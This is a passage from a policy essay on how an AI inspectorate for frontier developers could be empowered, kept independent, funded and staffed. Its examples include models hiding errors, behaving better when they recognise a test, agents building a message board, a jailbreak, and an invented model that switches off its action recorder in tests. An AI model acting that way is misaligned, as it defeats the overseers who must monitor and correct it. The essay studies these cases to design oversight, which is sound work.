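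The new authority has been much more willing to say no. In 2021 it stopped TEPCO from restarting its largest plant because of poor security, and kept the ban in place for more than two and a half years. In 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, at Tsuruga, because there might be an active fault underneath. This strictness has a drawback, since long closures made Japan import more fossil fuel. The authority was also not completely insulated from the economy ministry. In 2022 officials from the two bodies privately discussed longer lives for old reactors. The authority's commissioners approved the change the next year by four votes to one, and the dissenter objected that no new scientific finding justified it.

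None of these cases proves that separation prevents accidents, because major accidents are rare and each government changed other rules at about the same time. Japan's case is the most encouraging because its regulator clearly behaved differently afterwards, but it also had new standards, new leaders and a public that had just lived through a disaster. An AI inspectorate might start without any of these advantages.

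A British AI inspectorate inside the technology department would have much the same conflict as Japan's old agency, even if its remit mentioned only safety. Putting it elsewhere would help, but somebody would still have to consider what the public loses when a useful model is delayed. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's proposal gives that judgement to ministers, who would have to defend it in Parliament. That seems better than asking inspectors to privately allow for economic growth whenever they find a fault.

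### A hospital's diagnostic tool

Suppose a British company makes a tool that reads chest X-rays and patients' notes and suggests diagnoses to hospital doctors. The tool runs on a frontier model that the company rents from a developer. The MHRA would oversee the tool, and a new AI inspectorate would oversee the developer.

| Matter | The MHRA checks | The AI inspectorate checks | They share |
|---|---|---|---|
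| Accuracy | Whether the tool finds disease reliably in the patients it is for, and whether doctors catch its mistakes | Whether the developer's own tests of the model are sound | Known weaknesses of the model |
| Updates | Whether the tool needs new clinical tests | Whether the developer records changes and warns its customers | The model version, and the date and nature of each change |
| Deception | Whether misleading explanations lead doctors to the wrong treatment | Whether the model hides errors or behaves better when it recognises a test | Evidence of concealment, including examples from hospitals |
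| Accidents | What happened to the patient, and whether hospitals should stop using the tool | What the developer's records show, and whether other products have the same fault | Incident reports, and plans for any suspension |

Model updates are the clearest example of why the two bodies would need each other. Before the tool went on sale, the company tested it on X-rays from 1,000 people with lung cancer, and it found 940 of the cancers. The developer then updates the model to make it better at programming. The tool would now find only 900 of those cancers, but nobody knows this. A hospital that sees 50 such patients a year would miss about five cancers instead of three, and could easily put the difference down to bad luck. Across 200 hospitals of that size, the tool would miss about 1,000 cancers a year instead of 600.

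The MHRA could eventually detect this by combining reports from many hospitals, but patients would already have gone without treatment. The inspectorate could know about the update on the day it happened, yet have no reason to suspect that it affected X-rays. If it passed the notice on at once, the MHRA could make the company repeat its test before hospitals used the new version, and neither body would need the other's expertise. The developer might also have to keep the old version running for a few weeks.

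Confidentiality would make some of this sharing difficult. An inspector who found that the model hid errors would want to tell the MHRA, even if the developer regarded her evidence as a trade secret. The MHRA would need to know what kinds of error the model hides and how often, but not how the developer trained it. Private companies also do much of the checking of higher-risk medical devices in Britain, and the manufacturer chooses and pays them. The inspectorate might reasonably be unwilling to send these companies a developer's secrets, so the MHRA would have to tell them which extra tests to require without always explaining why.

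The two bodies could also disagree about what to do. If the inspectorate suspended the whole model because it was too good at hacking, hospitals might lose a tool that was finding cancers. The MHRA should therefore have a chance to explain the consequences for patients before a suspension. It should not have a veto, because it would be judging only the effects on medicine.

### Duplication and gaps

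The most obvious drawback of adding an inspectorate is that developers might have to answer the same question twice. They already face this problem with existing regulators, and an inspectorate could reduce it by collecting technical information once and passing on what each regulator needs. It would make the problem worse if it just sent another questionnaire. Lord Young, a Conservative peer, fears that more paperwork would help large companies that can afford compliance departments and hurt small ones. His concern is a good reason to leave the maker of the X-ray tool to the MHRA, but it hardly applies to frontier developers, which can afford compliance departments.

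Britain could try coordinating its existing regulators better before creating a new body. Computer Weekly reports that regulators told the human rights committee they needed more money and closer cooperation. The data protection, competition, communications and financial regulators already have a joint forum, which could agree on common questions and share experts at little cost. It would be worth having even alongside an inspectorate. But it can't inspect a developer's training runs if none of its members has the right to do so.

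A new inspectorate could create new gaps in oversight. For example, the MHRA might assume that the inspectorate had checked a model for deception, when the inspectorate had tested it only on programming. Each body should therefore publish what it has not checked as well as what it has.

An inspectorate for frontier developers would also fail to address many present harms. Lord Holmes, who called the June debate, complained that AI rejects young job applicants without their knowledge, and asked what happens in fields with no competent regulator. A fairly simple program can reject people unfairly, so inspecting OpenAI or Anthropic would do little for these applicants.

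## What powers and remit would an inspectorate need?

An AI inspectorate would need legislation to give it its powers. In the United States, Trump's June executive order lets the government see some models early, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the order's section on early access does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had already suggested either an authority that could identify and punish unsafe practices, or licences for releasing frontier models and perhaps for developing them. Wills has since developed a fuller model that combines four powers.

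### Wills's four powers

The law would start by banning developers from training the largest models without supervision, as Wills proposes, so inspectors would not need an invitation. Developers would regularly report their activities, safety measures and test results, and officials could follow up on anything that worried them.

They would do this through rights of access to documents, systems and staff. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills's work, proposes that inspectors should see any evidence the developer's own safety team relies on or should rely on. That includes the reasoning a model writes out, logs of its output with customers' identities removed, versions of the model with fewer safeguards and sometimes the training data. The essay leaves out training algorithms, which are commercially very sensitive, and predicts that inspectors won't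 need them. That prediction seems too confident, because when OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol learning to hide its errors, anyone trying to explain the behaviour would have wanted to know exactly how the training worked. Inspectors could ask for such details only when a finding depended on them.

The essay also describes a useful rule from finance that bars employees from discussing work on personal email or messaging apps, so that supervisors can read what they write. The rule can't stop managers from talking privately in person.

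Officials would choose for themselves what to examine, so that they could ask questions nobody has asked before. Such questions are hard to prepare for, whereas a developer can learn to give good answers to a fixed questionnaire without becoming any safer.

Finally, officials could "prohibit, delay, order modifications to, or undo" the deployment of a model, in Wills's words. Undoing a deployment works only while the developer controls the model, so an inspector would have to act on an open-weight model before people can download it. The power should also cover training and use inside the company, where the July attack began.

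These are large powers, and Wills doesn't recommend them for every risky industry. In his full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he says governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, where the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could achieve that goal. Tarullo (2026) points out that bank supervision has few parallels in American administrative law, and that almost everyone, including the banking agencies, put considerable blame on it for three large bank failures.

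A government could therefore start with something lighter, such as a register of frontier models, which *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses. Officials would at least know which models exist, but they would not have learned from a register in June that OpenAI's agents had built a message board.

### Access without a stop power, and the reverse

An inspector who has full access but no power to give orders depends on other people to act. Managers will often take her advice, since most want to fix a dangerous fault, and a court may later use her records. But if she asks for another week of tests, the company can refuse and go ahead without them. It also has less reason to answer her questions fully if it faces no consequences for failing to do so.

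Officials who can stop a model but can't inspect the company have the opposite problem, because they don't know enough to use the power well. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, adds some detail about the directive that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market on 12 June. It did not follow a systematic evaluation. Another company had discovered a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, and had told officials who had played no part in the earlier safety tests. Sexton complains that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and got very different treatment. (His source for the comparison is an article about programming, which doesn't show that the two models were equally dangerous.)

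Because officials had no access to Anthropic's records, they could do little except leave the model alone or remove it from everyone. They also couldn't verify the company's repairs. With the records, they might have found that a smaller measure would do, such as restricting the model to customers whose identity the company had checked.

*The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* sets out a minimum system: a safety standard, an independent audit against it before release, authority to block a model that fails, and incident reports afterwards. This combines access with the power to block a model, but only at the point of release, which would have been too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face.

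### Three proposals

The most complete American plan is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group. It proposes that government examiners inspect every large developer continuously, on the model of the Federal Reserve's bank teams. Sexton's memo, from the same month, concentrates on vetting models before release. Alexander Oldham, a Californian, wanted the state's voters to approve the third proposal, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), which called for an independent state AI Safety Commission.

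| | ARI | Third Way | California measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have begun or finished training a model with at least 10^26 calculations and spent at least $100m on training in the past year | Developers releasing frontier models in the United States, defined by training volume and capability, with no figures | Companies with large research operations in California that pass two of six tests of size and control a model above a capability threshold |
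| When officials act | Continuously, including during internal use | Mainly before public release, with evaluation during development and afterwards | Before a significant increase in a model's abilities, use or autonomy |
| Who decides | A federal regulator, or named senior officials in an emergency | CAISI, or a system of licensed private verifiers | A commission of seven |
| How long a stop can last | 72 hours in an emergency, unless the government asks a court for more | Not specified, but with a time limit | 180 days for an ordinary delay; 14 days in an emergency, with an extension of up to 60 days after a hearing |
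| Appeal | A court must approve an extension, and the losing side can appeal | No procedure given | Fast court review, with a first hearing within 72 hours for an emergency order |

The threshold matters because companies below it would not be inspected. The campaign group ControlAI would require a licence to train a model with 10^25 calculations, a tenth of ARI's figure. ARI accepts that computing power is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, since better methods let developers achieve the same results with less. Developers can also improve a model by letting it reason for longer after training, and a threshold based on training doesn't count that computing power. ARI wants the regulator to review the figure regularly and eventually replace it with a measure of capability.

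Capability thresholds go out of date too. Until the Californian commission wrote its own rules, a company would have had to give notice if its model improved by 20% on any of several standard tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. A model that already answers 90% of the questions correctly can't improve by 20%, so this rule would have missed even a very large advance in the best models. (The measure had other triggers, including a 50% increase in computing power.)

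A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that regulators may struggle to keep such criteria current, and suggests regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models instead of the models themselves. ARI's spending test partly does this, and it also protects small competitors. If dealing with inspectors cost $5m a year (an invented figure), that would equal 5% of the training budget of a company spending $100m on training. Anthropic earned as much in less than an hour in the third quarter of 2026. However, the spending test would exempt a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

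An author at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects that frontier developers will need some form of licence, but wants it combined with liability and rules against abuse of market power. Under the California measure, companies whose safety plans the commission had certified could expand a model's abilities after 14 days' notice, while others had to wait 45. The commission could delay an uncertified company for only one reason, to stop it getting ahead of certified competitors with better protections. These rules would reward companies for becoming safer, but they would also help established leaders against challengers.

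The measure's more serious weakness was that the commission could not use these delay orders against the whole industry, or against any company for lacking a safeguard that no certified company had shown to be feasible. OpenAI says every major developer has found the kind of problem behind the July attack. If that is right, the commission probably could not have issued an ordinary delay order and would have needed an emergency order instead. A danger that nobody knows how to prevent seems a better reason to delay an industry than one that some companies have already dealt with.

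Governments could require one licence before development begins, with conditions throughout, or separate licences for different stages, according to an article in Lawfare. Wills's model is closer to the single licence. In Third Way's model, the decisive step comes at release, when delay is most visible and costs the developer most. Sexton admits that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, while developers release models every few months. California addressed this problem by treating the commission's failure to respond as approval. That protects developers from a slow office, but a governor who disliked the law could defeat it by leaving the office short of staff.

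### What happened to the California measure

Californians never voted on Oldham's measure, which needed 546,651 signatures, according to the California Secretary of State. Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* records that he filed it on 1 December 2025 and could begin collecting signatures on 5 February 2026. He withdrew it three weeks later. The official notice to county election offices gives no reason (Hackeling, 2026, *Initiative*), so the withdrawal is not evidence of how people would have voted.

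The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) estimated that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, most of which companies would pay through fees and penalties. It also warned that companies might change their research or investment in California. Oldham had expected some to leave, and his measure required 90 days' notice before a company moved its main research operations out of the state. A federal inspectorate would have less trouble with this, because companies could not avoid it by moving to another state.

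### Permanent oversight of companies

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants outsiders stationed at each developer all the time, reading its Slack messages, examining logs, eating in the cafeteria and asking to speak to executives. He makes a good case for continuous access, arguing that many of the worst dangers come from decisions such as how to set up a training run, which managers may make long before there is a product to test.

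However, Leicht doesn't want government employees to do this work. He thinks that the American government currently lacks the expertise, that developers' staff would stop talking in front of officials, and that placing officials inside private companies would be too intrusive, which he compares to the Chinese Communist Party's presence in industry. In his plan, independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government would decide what to do about their findings.

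His worry about intrusion is reasonable, especially after the White House's dispute with Anthropic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a government body monitoring AI chips could learn a great deal about companies and the public, and might gain control over what people do with AI. But American nuclear inspectors and bank examiners have worked inside private companies for decades without turning those companies into arms of the state. The limits on how an inspector may use information matter more than who employs her. The law could forbid inspectors to pass on what they learn except for listed reasons, such as a danger to patients.

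Leicht doubts that Congress will act soon, so he would start without a law. If something went wrong, a White House official would phone the developer and tell it to let the evaluators in. He admits that this is objectionable and may not be constitutional, but thinks companies would comply. They might, since OpenAI appears to have restricted GPT-5.6 after only a request. But a phone call leaves no written reasons for a court to review, and the next official can ask for something different.

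### An inspection from report to publication

Suppose a developer is training a new model, and in 30 of 1,000 test attempts the model switches off the software that records its actions. The case and its figures are invented, but the procedure borrows from several of the proposals. The law in this example requires the developer to tell the inspectorate within four business days, the deadline ARI sets for reporting a sudden advance in automated research.

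The next morning, an inspector asks for logs of all 1,000 attempts, the model's written reasoning and the records of earlier tests. She reads them on the developer's computers, at its offices. Wills warns that supervisors who can see company secrets become targets for hackers. A stolen copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would be worse than a stolen document, because the thief could run the model. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* therefore recommends that inspectors study models on site and never take a copy away.

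Even the fear of leaks could do harm. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that a developer unsure that its secrets are safe might speed up its work to stay ahead of competitors who could learn them. Oldham's measure would have made unauthorised disclosure by the commission's staff a crime punishable by up to a year in jail. A penalty doesn't stop an inspector from remembering what she has read, which is one reason to limit what she sees of training methods.

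She interviews the engineer who ran the test and then, separately, his manager. Another employee comes to her unprompted and says that the model did the same thing three weeks earlier, but the team blamed a software fault. Under OpenAI's terms for Apollo, an evaluator approached like this would have to tell the company before discussing the matter properly. The inspector asks for the earlier logs, which the developer can't refuse, and they confirm the employee's account.

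The developer says it has corrected the training, and that the model has now left the recorder alone in 100 attempts out of 100. That is encouraging but doesn't rule out a lower rate of failure. If the model still switched off the recorder 1% of the time, it would have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of passing all 100 attempts. The inspector has the test repeated 1,000 times, with changes that make it harder for the model to recognise, and the model fails eight times.

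The developer could fairly object that the tests are too immature to justify stopping anything, since nobody can say whether eight failures in 1,000 make a model too dangerous to use. But a failure is more informative than a pass, because it shows that the model can do what was tested for, whereas a model may pass by recognising the test. An inspectorate that acts on particular failures therefore has an easier job than the one Sexton wants, which must declare every model safe before release. He accepts that calling a model safe is an assessment and not a scientific fact.

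The inspector also doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous if the developer has broken its own rules. ARI would make each developer state in its published safety framework when it will stop development or deployment. In this case, the framework bars staff from using any model that disables monitoring unless a second monitor is running. The inspector finds that staff are already using the model to write code, with no second monitor. On the ninth day, a senior official signs a provisional order. Under the order, training can continue, but staff must stop using the model on internal systems until the second monitor works.

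ARI's emergency power probably wouldn't cover this order, because a court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Oldham's would fit better, since it allowed emergency orders against "active circumvention of required safety controls". ARI does say that development or deployment should halt during a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate, but it sets no time limit, so an inspector could hold up a model for months by continuing to disagree. It would be better to let officials issue short, narrow orders on modest evidence and require stronger evidence for longer or broader ones.

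The developer has three days to reply. It shows that in five of the eight failures the recorder had already crashed before the model touched it, and the inspector agrees. It also says the order is costing it $2m a day and proposes letting the model work only on code unrelated to monitoring. The official accepts this for most projects but keeps the restriction on the systems that run training, which the developer still thinks goes too far.

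Under ARI's procedure for emergency orders, an order lapses unless the government goes to court within 72 hours. This is a useful protection against arbitrary decisions, because a developer may be afraid to sue. Leicht thought OpenAI and Anthropic would not risk their stock market listings by suing. The same procedure could apply to provisional orders, with the remaining restriction staying in force while the court decides.

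The judge asks whether the law allows the order, whether the logs support it and whether something less restrictive would work. She doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe. She hears the most sensitive evidence in private. Three remaining failures are enough for a short restriction that follows the developer's own rule, though they would be poor grounds for a six-month sales ban. She upholds the order for 14 days, on condition that the official writes down exactly what will end it.

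That condition addresses Ball's complaint that, in June, nobody knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Oldham's measure likewise required every delay order to list the deficiencies and the steps needed to correct them. Once the company showed that it had taken those steps, the commission had 30 days to respond. Thirty days is slow for this industry, and a delay of the full 180 days could take up most of the model's commercial life.

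The second monitor is running by the twentieth day, and the order ends after an inspector tests it. Other developers have already received a warning about the model's behaviour, which leaves out how the company trained it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes a similar arrangement, in which developers that contribute reports learn about risks and fixes from the others, but only the government sees commercially sensitive details.

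The inspectorate publishes its report once the developer has made the repair, or 60 days after the order if the repair isn't finished by then. Waiting avoids advertising a weakness that others could still exploit, and the deadline stops the developer from delaying publication by repairing slowly. The developer can correct mistakes in the report and ask the inspectorate to remove trade secrets, but the inspectorate makes the final decision and describes what it left out and why.

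### Catastrophic risks, or also privacy, discrimination and jobs?

ARI would confine its regulator to five kinds of risk: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, hacking, AI that automates AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models that escape human control. The regulator could add risks to this list but not remove any. Oldham's commission would have had a much broader remit, covering lost jobs, threats to democracy and dangerous concentrations of power as well as safety and loss of control.

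Kolt (2024) is surely right that policymakers have a duty to deal with fairness and privacy as well as rare disasters, but the same officials need not do both. Wills worries that an inspectorate's remit will grow until it neglects the most serious risks. If an inspectorate with 120 inspectors also had to handle 10,000 privacy complaints a year, and each took one person a day, the complaints would occupy about 45 inspectors, more than a third of the staff, assuming 220 working days a year. Complainants would also want an answer soon, so managers would find it hard to put their cases aside to study a training run in which nothing had gone wrong yet.

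Job losses are the harm least suited to an inspectorate's remit. The California commission could have made a company compensate workers, but only after finding substantial evidence that its systems, or very similar ones, had caused identifiable job losses. A company that had paid in advance would have got a refund or credit if the losses did not happen within three years. Deciding such cases would take economists, who would get little help from knowing how a model behaves in a test. Taxes, benefits and retraining also seem better ways to help people who lose their jobs than delaying one company's next model.

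But an inspectorate with a very narrow remit could lose public support. Most people have no experience of an AI catastrophe, while many worry about their jobs or have had a computer reject them without explanation. They might see a body that ignored these concerns as a service for the industry, or as a distraction. Oldham put worker protection in his measure's title, evidently because he thought it would appeal to voters. A government under pressure from developers can more easily cut an inspectorate that few people care about. This is a guess about politics, but CAISI's experience in 2026 suggests that a technical body with few defenders outside its field is vulnerable.

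The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that Britain openly present any narrow AI safety bill as only the first part of its work on AI. That would help if the other parts followed. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* recommends clear routes for referring privacy and discrimination issues to other regulators, but acknowledges that this would be difficult in practice.

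A workable compromise would let the inspectorate issue orders only about severe risks, but require it to report other problems to the bodies that can deal with them. For example, an inspector who discovers that a developer has kept medical conversations it promised to delete would have to tell the data protection regulator. The inspectorate could publish how many such cases it refers each year and what happened to them. The public would then benefit from its access to the companies without inspectors having to settle every complaint. ARI's proposal that the whole system expire after nine years unless Congress renews it would also give legislators a set date to check whether the remit had grown too far.

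Even if an inspectorate's remit is narrow, the law should let it investigate any failure of a kind that could become catastrophic with a more capable model, even when the failure itself did little damage. An inspectorate that could investigate only catastrophes would have had to ignore the attack on Hugging Face.

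## How could an inspectorate be kept independent, funded and staffed?

Developers would press an inspectorate that could delay a model's release to be quick and lenient. Politicians would put pressure on it too, perhaps to spare a favoured company or to punish one that had quarrelled with the government. Protecting the inspectorate from one group can leave it more exposed to the other. Ministers who can dismiss a chief inspector for being too friendly with developers can also dismiss one for being too strict. If developers fund the inspectorate directly, the legislature can't cut off its money, but developers may try to withhold it.

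### Appointment and dismissal

Legislatures usually combine several protections for a regulator's leaders. A fixed term allows an official to stay in post when the government changes. If a board makes the decisions, anyone who wants a particular outcome has to persuade several people, and no government can replace them all at once if their terms end in different years. If the law allows dismissal only "for cause", a president or minister needs grounds such as neglect of duty and can't remove someone over a policy disagreement.

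The seven governors of the Federal Reserve have all of these protections. They serve staggered 14-year terms and a president may remove them only for cause, as CPA Practice Advisor's *Supreme Court Rules Trump May Fire Heads of Independent Agencies* notes. One term ends every two years, so a president can count on filling only two seats in four years, though governors often leave early and open up more. However, a bad choice can stay for a very long time. Five-year terms would suit an AI inspectorate better, because an expert's knowledge of the technology could be badly out of date after 14 years. But if one member of a five-person board left each year, a president would have appointed a majority by the third year.

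Investors seem to care whether a regulator is independent of politicians. In American states where a political appointee chairs the bank supervisor, state-chartered banks pay more for loans and capital than federally chartered banks in the same state. The gap widens before an election for governor. Investors apparently worry that such a supervisor might overlook a bank's problems for political reasons.

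### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves possible

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without claiming any wrongdoing. The law allowed him to remove her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down that restriction by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority reasoned that the constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it on his behalf. The commission exercises that power when it writes binding rules, judges cases under them and sues companies.

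If a federal AI inspectorate had the power to suspend models, the president could probably dismiss its leaders at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Supreme Court thinks an agency exercises executive power whenever it enforces a law against private parties. Ordering a developer to suspend a model would almost certainly count.

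The majority makes the serious argument that when one president is responsible for a decision, voters can hold him accountable because they know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Officials whom nobody could dismiss might hold back a useful model for years on poor evidence. The court also thinks that agencies free of the president often come to depend on Congress instead. But voters can judge a dismissal only if they learn the reason for it, and accounts of why Collin Burns lasted four days at CAISI still rest on unnamed sources.

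Congress can't protect AI inspectors from dismissal by putting them inside the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep the Fed governors' protection from being fired without cause. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the court treated the Fed as one of a class of bodies that do not exercise executive power. But Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) quotes the court's warning that Congress may not give the Fed regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Inspecting AI companies surely has less to do with monetary policy than supervising banks does.

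An inspectorate that only investigated and reported might keep its protection from dismissal. The court contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can help Congress make laws. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency Removals, Carves Out Fed* (2026) takes this to suggest that courts may treat agencies with more limited functions differently. Congress could therefore create a body that inspects developers and reports to Congress, and let another agency issue orders. Its head might have similar protection to the head of the Government Accountability Office, whom the president can't dismiss during a 15-year term.

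That design has two weaknesses. First, forcing private companies to open their files may count as carrying out a law against them, particularly if the purpose is to enforce a safety standard. In 2025, Trump dismissed a member of the NTSB, which mainly investigates. Second, even if the courts accepted the design, the inspectors could only recommend a stop, and the president could still fire at will the official who decided. The design would, however, make it harder for a president who ignored a warning to suppress it.

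The Congressional Research Service describes some weaker protections that remain. The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee. Congress can set a quorum, the number of members who must be present before a board can act, or require more than a simple majority for a decision. If the inspectorate had a five-member board with three members from the president's party, requiring four votes for any order would give the other party a say, but it would also let two members block the suspension of a dangerous model. It would be better to require four votes to overrule the inspectors or to keep a report secret.

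A quorum rule can also help a president who wants the agency to do nothing. After Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board lacked a quorum for most of that year. An AI law could let career inspectors keep their access and issue short-term orders while the inspectorate's board lacked a quorum.

Congress might also try to protect from dismissal a chief inspector appointed by the board rather than the president. The court has twice allowed such protection for some lower-ranking officers, but the Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may have cast doubt on those decisions. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Congress might never have created some agencies if it had known that presidents could dismiss their leaders, so a court might strike down more than the rule on dismissal. A new law should therefore state whether the inspectorate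 survives if its leaders lose their protection. California would have more freedom, because *Slaughter* concerns the president's powers and not a state governor's.

### The Office for Nuclear Regulation

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has the legal protection that Congress can no longer easily provide. Parliament made it a separate public corporation in 2014. Ministers appoint its chair and other non-executive board members and can give it general directions, but the law normally stops them from telling it how to decide a particular case. Parliament put it under the work and pensions department, which had no role in promoting nuclear power. The nuclear industry pays nearly all of the regulator's costs.

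A British AI inspectorate could copy most of this. It should probably also have to publish any direction it receives, so that ministers could change its priorities only in public. But Parliament can rewrite the rules whenever the government has a majority. In November 2025 a government-appointed taskforce blamed overcautious regulation for part of the high cost of British nuclear projects, and ministers welcomed its findings. They may have been right, since excessive caution has drawbacks too. Legal independence did not prevent political pressure on the regulator, but it meant ministers had to argue for a change in public.

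### Who should pay?

If the legislature funds the inspectorate each year, developers cannot withhold payment. They can still lobby for a smaller budget, and legislators can threaten to cut it after an unpopular decision. In the United States, inspections might also stop during a government shutdown, such as the 43-day one in autumn 2025, while developers could continue training models.

A levy on AI companies would fund an inspectorate without a yearly budget vote. *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators* (Perkins, 2020) notes that American banks already pay fees to their supervisors. But a regulator funded this way may fear losing a large payer. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that oversaw savings banks, depended on their fees, and Washington Mutual alone provided 12% to 15% of its revenue between 2003 and 2008. The agency's examiners recorded more than 500 serious problems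 at the bank over five years, yet the agency's managers took little firm action until shortly before September 2008, when the bank collapsed in the largest bank failure in American history.

Lenders could also choose their regulator to some extent. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress later abolished. The fees gave the agency a reason to keep its biggest bank happy, but they don't fully explain its leniency, because its leaders already believed in light regulation.

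If about five developers paid an AI levy, each would contribute a fifth of it on average, a larger share than Washington Mutual contributed to its regulator's budget. Depending on so few companies would be less dangerous in one respect, because a developer could not move to a rival inspectorate unless the law created one. But a merger or bankruptcy could suddenly remove a fifth of the budget, and five rich companies could easily agree to challenge the levy in court. The legislature should therefore fix the total for several years and divide it by a formula, with the remaining companies covering any shortfall. The tax authority could collect the levy, so that inspectors never had to ask a developer for money. A reserve worth six months' spending would keep them working during a lawsuit.

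Even then, politicians could interfere. The SEC cut the accounting board's budget even though companies pay for it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so it doesn't need a yearly vote in Congress. But in February 2025 its acting head, Russell Vought, a Trump official, told the Fed that the bureau needed no more money for the next quarter. After *Slaughter*, an inspectorate's head could do the same if the president wanted the inspectorate idle, unless the law required her to collect and spend a minimum amount.

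Charging for each inspection is fair because the riskiest companies pay most. The NRC already charges nuclear companies by the hour for much of its inspection work. But an inspectorate that depended on such fees would have a reason to prolong easy inspections, and companies would have a reason to dispute every extra day. A developer might also hesitate to report a fault if the report led to a bill. So the fees could sensibly cover unusual costs, such as repeating tests after a company had given misleading answers, but not the inspectors' salaries.

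Nguyen and colleagues want no industry money to fund the standards that define what counts as safe, but they would let developers pay for shared testing equipment. Keeping the money separate is reasonable, but where it comes from matters less than whether a developer can withhold it. Taxes on AI companies, for example, already help pay for the courts that hear cases against them. Nguyen and colleagues also propose tying several years of funding to guaranteed model access. This seems more important than separating the money, because a developer could otherwise keep paying the inspectors while giving them less access to its models.

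### An illustrative budget

Suppose the inspectorate assigns 20 inspectors to each of five developers and employs another 150 technical staff whom all the teams share. Suppose also that these employees cost an average of $400,000 each, including salaries, pensions, security checks and protected offices, and that the inspectorate rents 2,000 advanced chips for its own tests at $3 an hour each.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
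|---|---|---|
| Developer teams | 5 × 20 × $400,000 | $40m |
| Shared technical staff | 150 × $400,000 | $60m |
| Rented computing | 2,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $3 | About $53m |
| Total | | About $153m |

The staff alone would cost ten times CAISI's whole budget and somewhat more than AISI's, but less than a third of the accounting board's. Anthropic could easily afford its share. A fifth of the staff costs would be 0.03% of its revenue, which was running at about $68bn a year in the third quarter of 2026.

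Computing is the least certain cost. Inspectors shouldn't copy a developer's best models onto rented chips, so they would have to run many tests on the developer's own machines. That would save rent but give the developer a way to limit their work. To prevent this, the law could entitle inspectors to a fixed share of each developer's computing capacity. Anthropic must pay $69.8bn within a year, mostly for computing, and 0.1% of that is about $70m, so even a small share could be worth a lot. Developers would complain about losing so much capacity, but a smaller guaranteed share, with a right to more after an incident, might be enough.

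### Recruitment and pay

An average cost of $400,000 per person would not match what developers pay their best researchers. In 2025 Anthropic often advertised salaries above $300,000 for research staff, plus shares. The ordinary American federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, although Congress lets several financial regulators set higher pay. AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered roughly £65,000 to £145,000, depending on seniority, which included a technical allowance on top of normal civil service pay.

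AISI also offers work that few other employers can, including early access to models from competing developers. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People who care about AI safety may accept less money for such work, but an inspectorate can't be sure they will stay, because they may want higher pay later, such as when they have children.

An inspectorate would find it harder to keep skilled inspectors during a boom. Bond and Glode (2013), in *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, use a mathematical model in which people choose between banking and regulation. In the model, banks attract the best regulators during booms, and misbehaviour rises. In a version that extends over time, young regulators learn on the job and the best of them move to banking in mid-career. These results are theoretical, but AI in 2026 had much the same conditions,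 with rapidly growing companies and a shortage of experts, so the inspectorate would be weakest when developers were expanding fastest.

Bonuses for good work might make inspectors harder to keep. Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz (2026) found in *Escaping Pay-for-Performance* that performance pay increased American regulators' effort and output but also led them to leave sooner. Those who left for the private sector earned starting salaries 53% higher than those of comparable leavers who had not been moved to performance pay. Perhaps they had become more skilled, or a good record had made their skill easier for employers to see. High basic pay and a small payment for each year of service would probably keep inspectors longer.

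Nguyen and colleagues recommend scholarships for students who agree to work for the government afterwards and a stable career that is more than "a waystation to frontier company employment". These measures would take years to produce experienced inspectors, so the first teams would have to include people who had worked for developers.

### Keeping inspectors from growing too close to developers

The inspectorate could get expertise quickly through secondments, in which staff work for it temporarily before returning to their employer. A researcher on secondment from OpenAI would already understand its monitoring system, but she would also know that her next promotion depended on the company. In 2013 British MPs criticised the big accounting firms for lending staff to the Treasury who helped write tax laws and then advised clients on using them. The safest secondments would come from universities,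 national laboratories and AISI. The inspectorate could still ask developers' employees for explanations, as long as they took no part in its findings.

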